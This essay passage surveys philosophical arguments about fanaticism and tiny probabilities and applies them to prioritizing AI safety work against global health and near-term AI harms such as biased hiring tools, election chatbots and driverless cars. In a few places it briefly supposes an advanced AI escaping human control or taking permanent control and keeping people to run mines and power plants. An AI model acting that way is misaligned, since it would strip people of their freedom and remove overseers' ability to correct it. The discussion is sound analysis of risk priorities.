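*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) gives an example in which nobody's honesty is in question. A donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets, which will certainly save one life, or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives. *Fanaticism* is the view that for any sure good v, and any probability ε above zero, there is some finite good V so large that an ε chance of V is better than v for certain. Anyone who maximizes expected value and sees no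 upper limit to value has to accept this, because an ε chance of V has the higher expected value whenever V exceeds v/ε.

### Fifty thousand good trades

Rejecting expected value doesn't avoid the problem by itself. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show this with a story about a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent. Each later swap multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by a thousandth of its current value. The person accepts 50,000 swaps and is left with almost no chance of any extra life.

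| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than one in 10²¹ |

The person dies that night. Each trade looked excellent and multiplied the expected number of years by 9.99, but together the trades exchanged a certain year of life for almost certain death.

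Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has one of three unattractive implications. On a *reckless* theory, one should take all the trades, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. On a *timid* theory, there is some point at which no increase in the payoff, however large, can make up for a tiny drop in probability. On a *non-transitive* theory, each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

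To prove this, suppose a theory is not timid. Then for any payoff, a large enough increase in its size more than makes up for a slight cut in its probability. Starting from a guaranteed payoff, we can reach any probability above zero by repeating this trade a finite number of times. If each step cuts the probability by 0.1% of its current value, reaching one in a million takes about 13,800 steps. Each prospect is better than the one before, so if "better than" is transitive, a tiny chance of the final payoff is better than a guarantee of the first, and the theory is reckless. The argument works equally well for lives saved or centuries of civilization, and it does not require multiplying probabilities by values.

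Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave non-transitivity aside, though some philosophers defend it. An obvious practical problem is that someone who accepted every trade but still preferred the first ticket to the last would pay to get the first one back, and the devil could then start the trades again.

### Rounding down to zero

The oldest timid approach is to ignore small probabilities. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed it in a 1714 letter, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of it in roughly the past dozen years.

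Smith argues that any decision rule must allow a margin of error, because people cannot calculate with perfect precision. Everybody agrees that we may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, so with a margin we may also ignore outcomes whose probability is very slightly above zero. Wilkinson replies that this rule needs a margin too. If we may ignore anything below ε, we may also ignore anything below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually everything. Smith's preferred version also doesn't rule out fanaticism, because when a gamble has finitely many outcomes, it sets the threshold below the probability of the least likely one.

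Monton argues that maximizing expected value gives good results in the long run, but each of us has only one life, which is too short for a one-in-a-quadrillion gamble to succeed. Wilkinson grants that this argument has force for decisions about one's own life. He thinks it is weaker in morality, because how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and a policy of taking such gambles will succeed if enough people follow it.

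The required number can be very large. If 8 billion people each took 10,000 independent gambles with a one in 10²⁰ chance of success, the chance of even one success would be below one in a million. Wilkinson notes that the universe may contain infinitely many decision-makers, which would be enough. But his reply also requires the gambles to be independent, and people who work to prevent an AI catastrophe on Earth are all betting on the same event. Monton's argument therefore still largely applies to their work.

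Any threshold for ignoring small probabilities also faces the problem of deciding what counts as one outcome. A 50% chance of ten happy years is too likely to ignore if it counts as a single outcome, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each extremely improbable. Beckstead and Thomas suggest fixing this by ignoring the best and worst outcomes, except to break ties, with the outcomes ignored at each end having a combined probability below the threshold.

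The repaired rule still treats nearly identical probabilities very differently. Suppose the threshold is one in 100,000. Then a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than a chance of creating a single life if the first probability is a trillionth of a percent below the threshold and the second is just above it. The rule also still allows long shots to win. A 1.1 in 100,000 chance beats any certain good if the prize is big enough, and few people who dislike gambling at one in 100,000 would be happy to gamble at 1.1 in 100,000.

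### A ceiling on value

Another way to be timid is to put an upper limit on how good things can get. Suppose x extra years of life have the value x/(x + 100), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. The dying person's first five trades raise the expected value from about 0.01 to 0.994. The sixth would lower it slightly, so the person stops with a 99.5 percent chance of 100,000 years, which seems much more sensible than continuing to trade.

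The same function has strange implications for other choices. Beckstead and Thomas describe two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10¹⁰ happy years for heads and an hour of misery for tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. If 10¹⁰ years is already close enough to the ceiling, the extra second of misery outweighs the increase from 10¹⁰ to 10⁸⁰ happy years, and the function ranks the first bet higher. Caution about long shots can't justify this choice, because heads and tails are equally likely.

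A ceiling on value can even make long shots more attractive. In a utopia, historians might be nearly certain that the past was as good as the present but unable to rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the historians are right, the world is already close to the ceiling, so a benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. There is much more room for improvement if the conspiracy theory is true. A policy that helps a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true, can therefore rank above one that helps everyone if the historians are right.

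Beckstead and Thomas also argue against all timid views. In their example, a machine has a 10 percent chance of switching on and saving 1,000 lives. Engineers offer to modify it so that, if it switches on, it has a 99 percent chance of saving 10,000 lives and otherwise saves 999. This is plainly an improvement. Each further modification multiplies the larger number by ten and lowers the smaller one by one. After a thousand modifications, the machine has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. Someone timid enough to prefer the original machine has to say which modification made it worse.

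### Different things to be averse to

Ordinary risk aversion doesn't prevent fanaticism. In the economists' usual account, a risk-averse person gets less value from each further unit of a good, but if the total value can still grow without limit, a large enough prize justifies taking any odds. The philosopher Lara Buchak instead adjusts the probabilities to give worse outcomes extra weight. If an agent squares the chance of winning, for example, one in a million is treated as one in a trillion. The prize then has to be a trillion times as good as the sure thing instead of a million times, but a large enough prize still justifies the gamble. Only a ceiling on value, or an adjustment so extreme that it amounts to rounding small probabilities down to zero, prevents fanaticism.

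Moderate risk aversion can still change which cause someone supports, and the direction of the change depends on what they are averse to. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023) distinguishes aversion to the worst states of the world, to making no difference or doing harm, and to acting on unknown probabilities. In a choice between a 99 percent chance of saving 10 people and a 1 percent chance of saving 1,200, the expected numbers saved are 9.9 and 12. People who choose the first option often say that they could not bear to let those 10 people die for nothing.

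This feeling is as much about the donor's own record as about the people at risk. If 100,000 donors faced the same choice independently, they would save about 990,000 people in total if they all played safe and about 1.2 million if they all gambled, with almost no risk of doing worse. So when the gambles are independent, donors who each insist on making a difference can leave more people to die. The argument doesn't apply to a single gamble that all the donors share, because the risk of failure doesn't average out.

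Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, examines the claim that risk avoidance makes preventing extinction less desirable because a surviving humanity faces serious risks of its own. Aversion to bad states of the world would seem to favor preventing extinction, but if the outcome someone most wants to avoid is a vast future full of suffering, survival is riskier than extinction.

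### The defense of fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks that people reject fanaticism mainly because it feels absurd, and that feelings about small probabilities are poor evidence. In one experiment, jurors were as willing to convict when a fingerprint match had a one in 100 chance of being false as when the chance was one in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1 percent risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. If our intuitions already treat 1 percent as zero, we shouldn't expect them to be reliable at one in a quadrillion. This weakens the case against fanaticism but doesn't support fanaticism itself, because the intuition that each of the devil's trades is a good one also involves numbers that nobody can picture.

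His positive case for fanaticism is that the alternatives are worse. People who reject it must let which option is best depend on remote events they cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt. In many cases, they must also refuse to rank two options the way they know they would if they learned more.

Beckstead and Thomas give a version of the argument from remote events. Suppose one policy has a minute chance q of creating n lives, and another has a chance p of creating N lives, where p is a trillion times q and N is a trillion times n. The second is clearly better. Now suppose a distant galaxy, which nobody here can influence, contains n lives in exactly those cases where the second policy would succeed. Counting the galaxy, the first policy gives n lives with probability p + q, and the second gives n + N lives with probability p. If the second is still better, a huge increase in the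 payoff has made up for a tiny drop in probability. Timid theories sometimes rule this out, so anyone who holds one has to let the distant galaxy reverse their judgment about which policy is better.

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that fanatics can't rely on the general principle behind this argument either. The principle, *separability*, holds that adding the same unaffected lives to both options never changes which is better. Russell's counterexample uses a coin that someone tosses until it lands heads, plus one separate bonus coin. Lottery W ignores the bonus coin and creates 2 lives if the first head comes on toss 1, 4 lives if it comes on toss 2, 8 on toss 3, and so on. Lotteries X and Y also depend on the bonus coin:

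| | Bonus heads: toss 1 | toss 2 | toss 3 | Bonus tails: toss 1 | toss 2 | toss 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X + Y | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

X has a one-half chance of creating 1 life, a quarter chance of 3 and an eighth chance of 7, while W has the same chances of 2, 4 and 8. W is therefore better than X, and better than Y for the same reason. By separability, W here and another W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But the bottom row shows that both pairs create exactly twice as many lives as a single W in every case, so neither pair can be better than the other.

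So we have to give up either full separability or the assumption that only the number of lives matters. Russell finds that weaker versions of separability, combined with stronger versions of other assumptions, can again support fanaticism. He says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true, and he regards every consistent view as very strange.

Fanaticism has further problems. A gamble like W has an infinite expected value, so a fanatic who goes by expected value prefers it to every prize it could yield. After winning, they would always trade the winnings for another turn. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless views in general lead to gambles of this kind unless they violate an even more basic principle, that a gamble which does at least as well as another whatever happens is at least as good. They also argue that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite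 good, and will keep pursuing that reward until somebody proves it impossible.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that if we average over moral theories the way expected utility theory averages over outcomes, even the slightest confidence in a reckless theory makes the whole average reckless. With this approach, we therefore can't settle the matter by being mostly timid and slightly reckless.

### Whether AI safety work is a long shot

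None of this would matter for AI safety if the relevant probabilities were ordinary, as many supporters say they are. According to *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, in the newsletter Thing of Things, people in the field put the chance of human extinction in the next decade at 10, 20 or 50 percent, never at one in a sextillion. The newsletter's writer is more skeptical and would guess 1 percent if forced to, about the share of people who have red hair.

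The essay also gives practical reasons to distrust extremely small probabilities. If we acted on chances of one in a sextillion, we would have to consider whether delaying a stranger on the way home might change which child the stranger conceives, and so produce or prevent a great moral leader. We would also be more exposed to the *optimizer's curse*, in which someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose value they have overestimated. The more speculative the estimates, the larger the likely error. A one-in-a-sextillion estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a million, while a 10 percent estimate can be at most ten times too low.

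One of the essay's readers, who works in AI safety, pointed out a better version of the objection, the one behind Thornley's coin story: even if the risk is large, a typical person may hardly be able to change it. The estimates in earlier sections give a rough idea of one person's chance of making the difference:

| Who acts | Chance of averting a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One of 8 billion people with equal shares in a ten-point reduction | 1 in 80 billion |
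| A donor of $5,000, at $100 million per microdoom | 1 in 20 billion |
| A donor of $5,000, at $4 million per microdoom | 1 in 800 million |
| The next researcher, if each doubling of effort removes 5 to 10 percent of a 10 percent risk | 6 to 11 in a million |

All of these depend on guesses about how well the work succeeds, but they suggest the answer is different for a small donor than for a full-time researcher.

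Gregory Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, proposes that chances of at least one in a million shouldn't count as Pascalian. Some smaller chances may not count either, though he thinks one in 10 billion reasonably does. He notes that people routinely guard against one-in-a-million risks and consider it prudent. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and an engine failure leads to a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airlines nevertheless use planes that can land on one engine, train pilots for engine failure in simulators, and have them plan for it before each takeoff. A pilot who skips the planning once will very probably get away with it, but we admire pilots who do it every time and don't dismiss their caution as Pascalian.

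Civil engineering is similar. Lewis estimates that there is perhaps one collapse per million building-years, or fewer. The rate is this low because designers, builders and inspectors each remove a little of the risk, so any one careful inspection makes hardly any difference. Lewis hopes that preventing existential catastrophe could become this kind of work, where success depends on a team rather than on any one person.

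Airlines operate millions of flights a year, so a one-in-a-million risk means several crashes a year, and safety rules have a visible record of preventing them. AI safety work will never have such a record for existential catastrophe. Lewis's example of asteroid defense is closer to AI safety. He puts the chance that a planet-killing asteroid hits the Earth at between one in a million and one in 10 million per century, and thinks most people are glad that somebody is watching for them. He concedes that society may spend too much on some of these precautions, but says this would be because the costs exceed the expected benefits, not because the probabilities are too small to count.

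### Single acts and whole fields

If we ignore probabilities below some cut-off, we can reach opposite conclusions about the same work depending on how we divide it up. Lewis estimates that crossing a road once without looking adds a risk of serious injury of about 8 in a million. With a cut-off of one in 100,000, a pedestrian could ignore that risk at every crossing. But someone who crosses one road a day for 80 years without looking has about a one in five chance of serious injury.

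The same thing happens with donations. Suppose a million people each consider a gift that would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in a billion. Together the gifts would lower it by 0.1 percentage points, which would in expectation save 8 million people now alive. If donors should ignore probabilities below one in a million, each should ignore the effect of their own gift, and nobody gives. A single foundation with the same total budget would lower the risk by a thousand times the cut-off. The money buys the same reduction either way, so it is hard to believe that the value of spending it depends on how many donors there are.

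Lewis therefore suggests a looser test. A risk reduction escapes the Pascalian worry if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it. The test needs some limit on what counts as reasonable, or we could rescue any long shot by bundling it with others. One natural requirement is that the contributions add up. A thousand researchers who study different safety problems can remove more risk than one. But a million people who pay Bostrom's mugger have hardly any better chance than Pascal did, because they all depend on the same man having magic powers.

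Voting is the usual test case for small contributions. In an election with N voters, the chance that one vote decides the result is between 1/N and 10/N, so with more than 10 million voters it is below one in a million. Lewis thinks voting can still be rational as a kind of charity, since everyone in the country gains if the better party wins. Commenters on Thornley's story, *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* (2026), raised two objections. One said that voters keep democracy working whatever the result, and another that each vote changes the winning margin, which affects what politicians do. If they are right, voting isn't a gamble, because each vote has a small but nearly certain effect.

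We can say that an AI safety researcher is certain to lower the risk of the world ending by ten in a million, or that the researcher has a ten-in-a-million chance of preventing the end of the world. Someone who maximizes expected value would treat these descriptions as equivalent, but a risk-averse donor would not.

### How attitudes to risk change the ranking

Rethink Priorities compared existential-risk projects with global health and animal welfare under different attitudes to risk to see how much the choice matters. The existential-risk projects are general profiles that don't represent AI safety in particular. Compared with "conservative" projects, "risky" ones have a higher expected value but are less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. The benefits last either 100 to 1,000 years or 10,000 to 100,000 years.

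The table shows some of the scores. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of good per $1,000, and −3 means at least 1,000 units of harm. The units differ between attitudes, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Project | Expected value only | Averse to making no difference or doing harm | Averse to unknown probabilities | Averse to the worst outcomes | Averse to the worst outcomes and unknown probabilities |
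|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, longer benefits | 5 | −5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Conservative, longer benefits | 4 | −3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Risky, shorter benefits | 3 | −3 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Conservative, shorter benefits | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Campaigns for cage-free hens | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Bed nets (Against Malaria Foundation) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

By expected value, the risky project with longer benefits does roughly 10,000 times as much good as bed nets. But for a donor who is moderately averse to making no difference or doing harm, it is worse than doing nothing, and so is every other existential-risk project. Someone who maximizes expected value would accept a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000 people over saving 10 for certain. Rethink Priorities estimates that a donor only somewhat more cautious, who requires at least a 3 percent chance, would turn down all four existential-risk projects.

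The negative scores come from the possibility of harm, so a project that could only help or do nothing would never score below zero under this method, however unlikely it was to help. A donor who dislikes risk therefore has more reason to ask whether a project could increase the danger than whether it will probably fail. The method also credits a project only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The middle column applies to donors who value a lower risk for its own sake but distrust the estimates. In that column, the conservative projects keep their full scores and the risky ones still fall below zero.

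Many of the inputs are guesses, and the assumed duration of the benefits alone changes the expected-value scores by a factor of about 100. Risk aversion also doesn't consistently favor global health. For example, a program to pass road safety laws, with about a 24 percent chance of success, has roughly the same expected value as bed nets but loses at least half its relative value under low to moderate aversion to making no difference.

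Rethink Priorities (2026) has since built a model with eight attitudes to risk, from pure expected value to heavy extra weight on avoiding harm, and uses it to divide donations among health, animal welfare and catastrophic-risk funds, including one for AI safety. Rethink Priorities spreads the money because it thinks giving everything to one cause would require extreme confidence about moral weights, the effects of our actions and attitudes to risk. It is less confident in how it splits the catastrophic-risk money than in its other splits, because the catastrophic-risk split depends on highly uncertain assumptions about how much existential risk each area poses.

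## Transformative scenarios compared with near-term applications of AI

The comparisons so far have been between AI safety work and causes outside AI, such as bed nets and animal welfare. Many critics think people who worry about AI should instead work on systems already in use, such as hiring tools that discriminate or chatbots that mislead voters. Researchers usually call this the dispute between near-term and long-term AI issues.

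### Four differences behind two labels

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers use the two labels for four different things. *Capabilities* are how advanced the AI system is, and *impacts* are how soon its effects arrive. *Certainty* is how well people understand the harm, and *extremity* is how large it could be. Each is a matter of degree, and an issue can be near-term in one respect and long-term in another. These examples illustrate some combinations:

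| Example | AI system | When the effects come | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool rejects qualified women | Today's | Now | High | Serious for the applicants |
| Data-hungry apps wear away the norm of privacy | Today's | Over decades | Low | Possibly very large |
| Driverless cars replace human drivers | Today's, improved | Over decades | Medium | Many lives a year |
| AI that outperforms every expert escapes human control | Far more advanced | Perhaps within a few years | Low | Existential |

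Only the first row fits one of the usual labels in every column. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect cases like the second row, where ordinary AI has slow and lasting effects.

The labels also obscure what people disagree about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed it was close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and tractable work on the problem was at the time.

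Capabilities and impacts concern time, but certainty and extremity explain why people choose one problem over another. These last two criteria conflict because the most extreme harms include events that have never happened, while good evidence usually comes from events that have happened many times. People who insist on good evidence will therefore mostly find smaller harms. Prunkl and Whittlestone think this conflict may be a central cause of the split between the two research communities. They add that moral views matter too. A person who thinks we should help the worst off first may work on fairness in AI whatever the probability of a catastrophe.

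Expected value multiplies how bad an outcome is by its probability, so it treats 1,000 certain deaths as being as bad as a one in 8 million chance of killing all 8 billion people. Much of the dispute is about whether anyone can estimate such a small probability well enough to trade one off against the other, and whether it would be right to do so.

### The case for working on present harms

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by four AI researchers including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, gives top priority to suffering that existing technology can cause. Governments can use facial recognition to track people and restrict their freedom, and anyone can use image generators to fake events. Researchers have documented such harms and proposed remedies.

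Researchers studying near-term AI can often find the people a system has harmed and ask them what happened, and they can check whether a remedy works. They cannot test a method for controlling superhuman AI on such a system until one exists. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, gives the example of chatbots during regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland. The group found that the safeguards against election misinformation did not reliably protect regional candidates. A company can correct that fault, and researchers can repeat the test at the next election.

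Richards and colleagues also argue that laws, research time and money are limited, so a society that makes extinction a top priority will do less about other dangers. They point out that an asteroid could destroy humanity, yet little money goes to deflecting asteroids because an impact is so improbable. They expect plenty of warning because AI depends on people for electricity, chips and raw materials. Before an AI system could do without people, it would need fully automated mines, factories and power plants, and each step towards such an economy would give people a chance to intervene.

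The asteroid comparison works only if the probabilities are similar. Lewis puts the chance of a planet-killing impact at no more than one in a million per century. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent for extinction from AI by 2100, one of the lowest group estimates, is 3,800 times as high. The argument that AI would depend on people is better, but it applies mainly to extinction. An AI system that took permanent control could keep people alive to run the mines and power plants, and this loss of control would also be an existential catastrophe.

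Richards and colleagues suspected that most AI researchers do not really believe in the danger, because they keep working on AI and do not want governments to control it the way they control nuclear technology. That inference is weaker now that more than half of the researchers in a recent survey said they want to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems.

Loi and colleagues object to the method of comparison itself. They say expected-value calculations look neutral because everybody agrees that extinction would be bad, but leave out values like dignity and justice, which nobody can multiply by trillions of future people. On a view that puts rights first, benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. They also think the focus on extinction suits AI companies, which can pay for research on distant dangers without changing how they make money.

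Rights limit what a company or government may do to people, whatever the expected benefits. Police, for example, may not keep using a face-recognition system that gets innocent people arrested just because its maker also funds research on extinction risk. It is less clear how rights should guide a donor who can pay for only one of two projects, since neither choice violates anyone's rights and the victims of a catastrophe would also have had a right to life.

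### Normal technology and speculative risk

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world as electricity did, slowly and under human control, because organizations adopt new technology cautiously in tasks where mistakes could do serious harm. On this view, discrimination, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than an AI takeover.

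They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against its makers' intentions, a *speculative* risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. In contrast, they think the uncertainty about nuclear war comes mostly from how events will unfold, so observation is unlikely to remove it.

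The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the distinction. It points out that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too, and that two skilled groups' estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one once differed tenfold. Nobody has a precise model of how AI will affect social trust either, yet Narayanan and Kapoor take the erosion of trust seriously. The paper also cites early March 2020, when some people thought a Covid-19 pandemic was too speculative to worry about because nobody had yet shown that the virus would spread as well elsewhere as in Wuhan.

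Even if the distinction holds, it gives no reason to neglect speculative risks. Astronomers took more measurements of the asteroid YR4 even though the true risk might have been zero. Research on misaligned AI is likewise especially valuable if it can tell us whether the danger is real. Narayanan and Kapoor want more funding for research on AI risks, and they mainly oppose restrictions on AI that are based on speculative risks.

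### How low a probability deserves attention

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the burden of proof falls on those who dismiss the risk of an AI catastrophe. He starts from a rule of risk management that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He was answering a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. Price argues that the editors needed to be extremely sure the concern was mistaken before setting it aside, and that they hadn't assembled the expertise to be that sure. Someone who is 99.9 percent sure that AI will not destroy humanity still faces an expected loss of 8 million lives.

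His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers estimated about one in 100. For AI, Price suggests the safety record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. That standard is hard to apply, because airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and nobody knows what would count as one flight for AI. But the exact limit hardly matters, because every group estimate of extinction risk in the earlier table is at least 38,000 times higher.

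Like other supporters, Price answers the worry about Pascal's mugging by noting that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. Even if those probabilities are right, a particular project may not reduce the danger, as Thornley's coin story illustrates.

Price's argument also depends on which mistake is worse. He borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they are not having, because missing a real one is much worse. Courts let some guilty people go free, because they consider it worse to convict the innocent. Price compares deciding whether to study existential risk to the emergency room, since a false alarm wastes some time and money. Narayanan and Kapoor apply a standard closer to the court's, because they are considering laws that restrict what people may build and publish. Someone can consistently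 accept both standards and fund research into a danger that they do not yet think justifies restrictions.

### Safer driving in the same unit

Driverless cars are one of the few near-term applications of AI with enough data for a comparison in lives. Waymo reports that its driverless taxis had driven about 271 million miles in five American cities and regions by June 2026, with 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance there. That is a 95 percent reduction, which implies about three such crashes instead of about 58.

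*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurers' research group IIHS, covers a wider range of crashes and finds a smaller but still large advantage. It reports 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers had, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so both results are weak evidence about rural roads or countries with different traffic. Three crashes are also too few to measure how many deaths the cars prevent.

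Assuming anyway that driverless cars could reduce road deaths worldwide by 68 to 95 percent, they would save about 0.8 to 1.1 million of the roughly 1.2 million lives lost in crashes each year. The table compares these figures with two estimates of extinction risk from the 2022 forecasting tournament. It again uses microdooms, with one microdoom representing 8,000 present lives.

| | Lives | Microdooms |
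|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes Waymo has avoided so far, if each would have killed one person | 55 | 0.007 |
| Safer driving worldwide, one year | 0.8–1.1 million | 100–140 |
| Safer driving worldwide, every year until 2100 | 60–84 million | 7,500–10,500 |
| Extinction from AI by 2100, superforecasters' median (0.38%) | 30 million | 3,800 |
| Extinction from AI by 2100, AI experts' median (3%) | 240 million | 30,000 |

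If the superforecasters are right, safer cars alone could save more lives this century than AI would take in expectation. By the AI experts' estimates, the expected deaths from extinction are about three to four times the road deaths that safer cars could prevent. Counting future generations would make extinction the much larger problem under either forecast, provided humanity would otherwise have a long future.

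This compares the sizes of two problems, but a person choosing a career needs to know how much they can change. Under the earlier assumption that each doubling of effort removes 5 to 10 percent of a 10 percent risk, the next AI safety researcher averts 6 to 11 microdooms. To save as many lives, someone would have to bring safer driving to the whole world two to six weeks earlier. If the risk is 1 percent, a few days earlier would be enough.

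Either achievement would be remarkable for one person. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to deploy driverless cars, so an additional engineer may hardly change the date. A lawyer who persuades a large country to permit them a year sooner might do far more. The two estimates also differ in how uncertain they are. The measured reductions in crashes could be wrong by a modest factor in the cities where the cars drive, and by more elsewhere, but an estimate of an additional AI safety researcher's effect could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

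Many harms cannot be measured in lives. A person who loses a job because of a biased hiring tool has been wronged, but any exchange rate between that harm and a microdoom would be arbitrary. The table therefore understates the importance of near-term work, though a full comparison would also have to include the freedom people would lose if AI permanently took control.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

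Many critics say that attention to extinction makes people care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants in the main groups read five news headlines with their opening lines, about either existential risks from AI, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that style would not differ between the groups.

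Participants then rated different harms. The table shows how far the existential-risk headlines moved the average rating compared with the control group.

| Rating | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
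| Impact of immediate harm, if it happens (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The only negative number in the last three rows is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, whereas most would be negative if the headlines had distracted people. That fall was just short of statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, and it did not appear again in the larger third study. A rough average of the two results is still a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so the experiments do not rule out a small effect. Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

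These experiments measured opinions shortly after people read a few headlines. Participants could rate every harm as serious, but a legislature with time for only one AI bill has to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point. The results are evidence against the idea that individuals become distracted, but they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

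The effect on institutions could be positive or negative. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes two simple models. In the first, a fixed amount of attention goes to AI's effects on society, so attention to extinction reduces attention to bias. In the second, concern about extinction may make people pay more attention to AI's dangers in general, and if enough of that added attention goes to bias, AI ethics and AI safety both gain.

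Events in 2023 fit the second model somewhat better. That spring, open letters and warnings from prominent scientists brought existential risk from AI into the news. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. In November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI that autumn covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. But three of the four discussions of risk at the British government's AI Safety Summit concerned catastrophic dangers.

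This evidence cannot show what would have happened without the warnings. ChatGPT had appeared a few months earlier, and it could have increased interest in every kind of AI risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes the same point against critics who blame talk of extinction for the boom in AI investment, since ChatGPT could have caused both the boom and the fear of extinction.

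The claim that existential risk dominates research is also doubtful. The AI Futures Project says that papers on bias, fairness and similar concerns outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment at major AI conferences by at least ten to one. Philanthropic money may be distributed differently. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety research. Critics of existential risk research who look at grants, and supporters who look at conference papers, can therefore each conclude that the other side has most of the resources.

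### Where the two kinds of work overlap

Present AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe without becoming superhuman. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses Toby Ord's idea of a *risk factor*, something that may not threaten humanity's future by itself but makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to survive. The standard example is war between great powers, which could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

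They describe several ways AI could be a risk factor. Governments that believe they are in an AI race may skip safety precautions, build autonomous weapons and cooperate less on other dangers. Technology companies can become hard for governments to regulate. For example, when Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. Governments can also use AI surveillance to gain power over their citizens.

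Even a small indirect effect of AI on extinction risk can matter a lot. If an AI race raised the chance of a great-power war by one percentage point, and such a war raised the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, the race would add 100 microdooms, the equivalent of 800,000 present lives. Both probabilities are invented, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not estimate them. They note that AI could also help people deal with existential risks, but do not try to determine which effect is larger.

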